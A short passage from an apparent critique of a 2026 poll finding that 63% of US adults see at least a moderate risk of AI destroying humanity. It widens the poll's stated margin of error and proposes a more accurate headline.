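5. How large is the uncertainty? The published margin is 2.2 points. Adding the earlier allowances for sample quality and wording gives 11.6 points, or a range of about 51% to 75%. A majority is still likely, but by much less than the published margin suggests.
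6. Does the number show how much people care? The question had no bearing on priorities, and in other 2026 polls few people ranked AI among their top issues.

An accurate headline would be "63% of US adults see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity".
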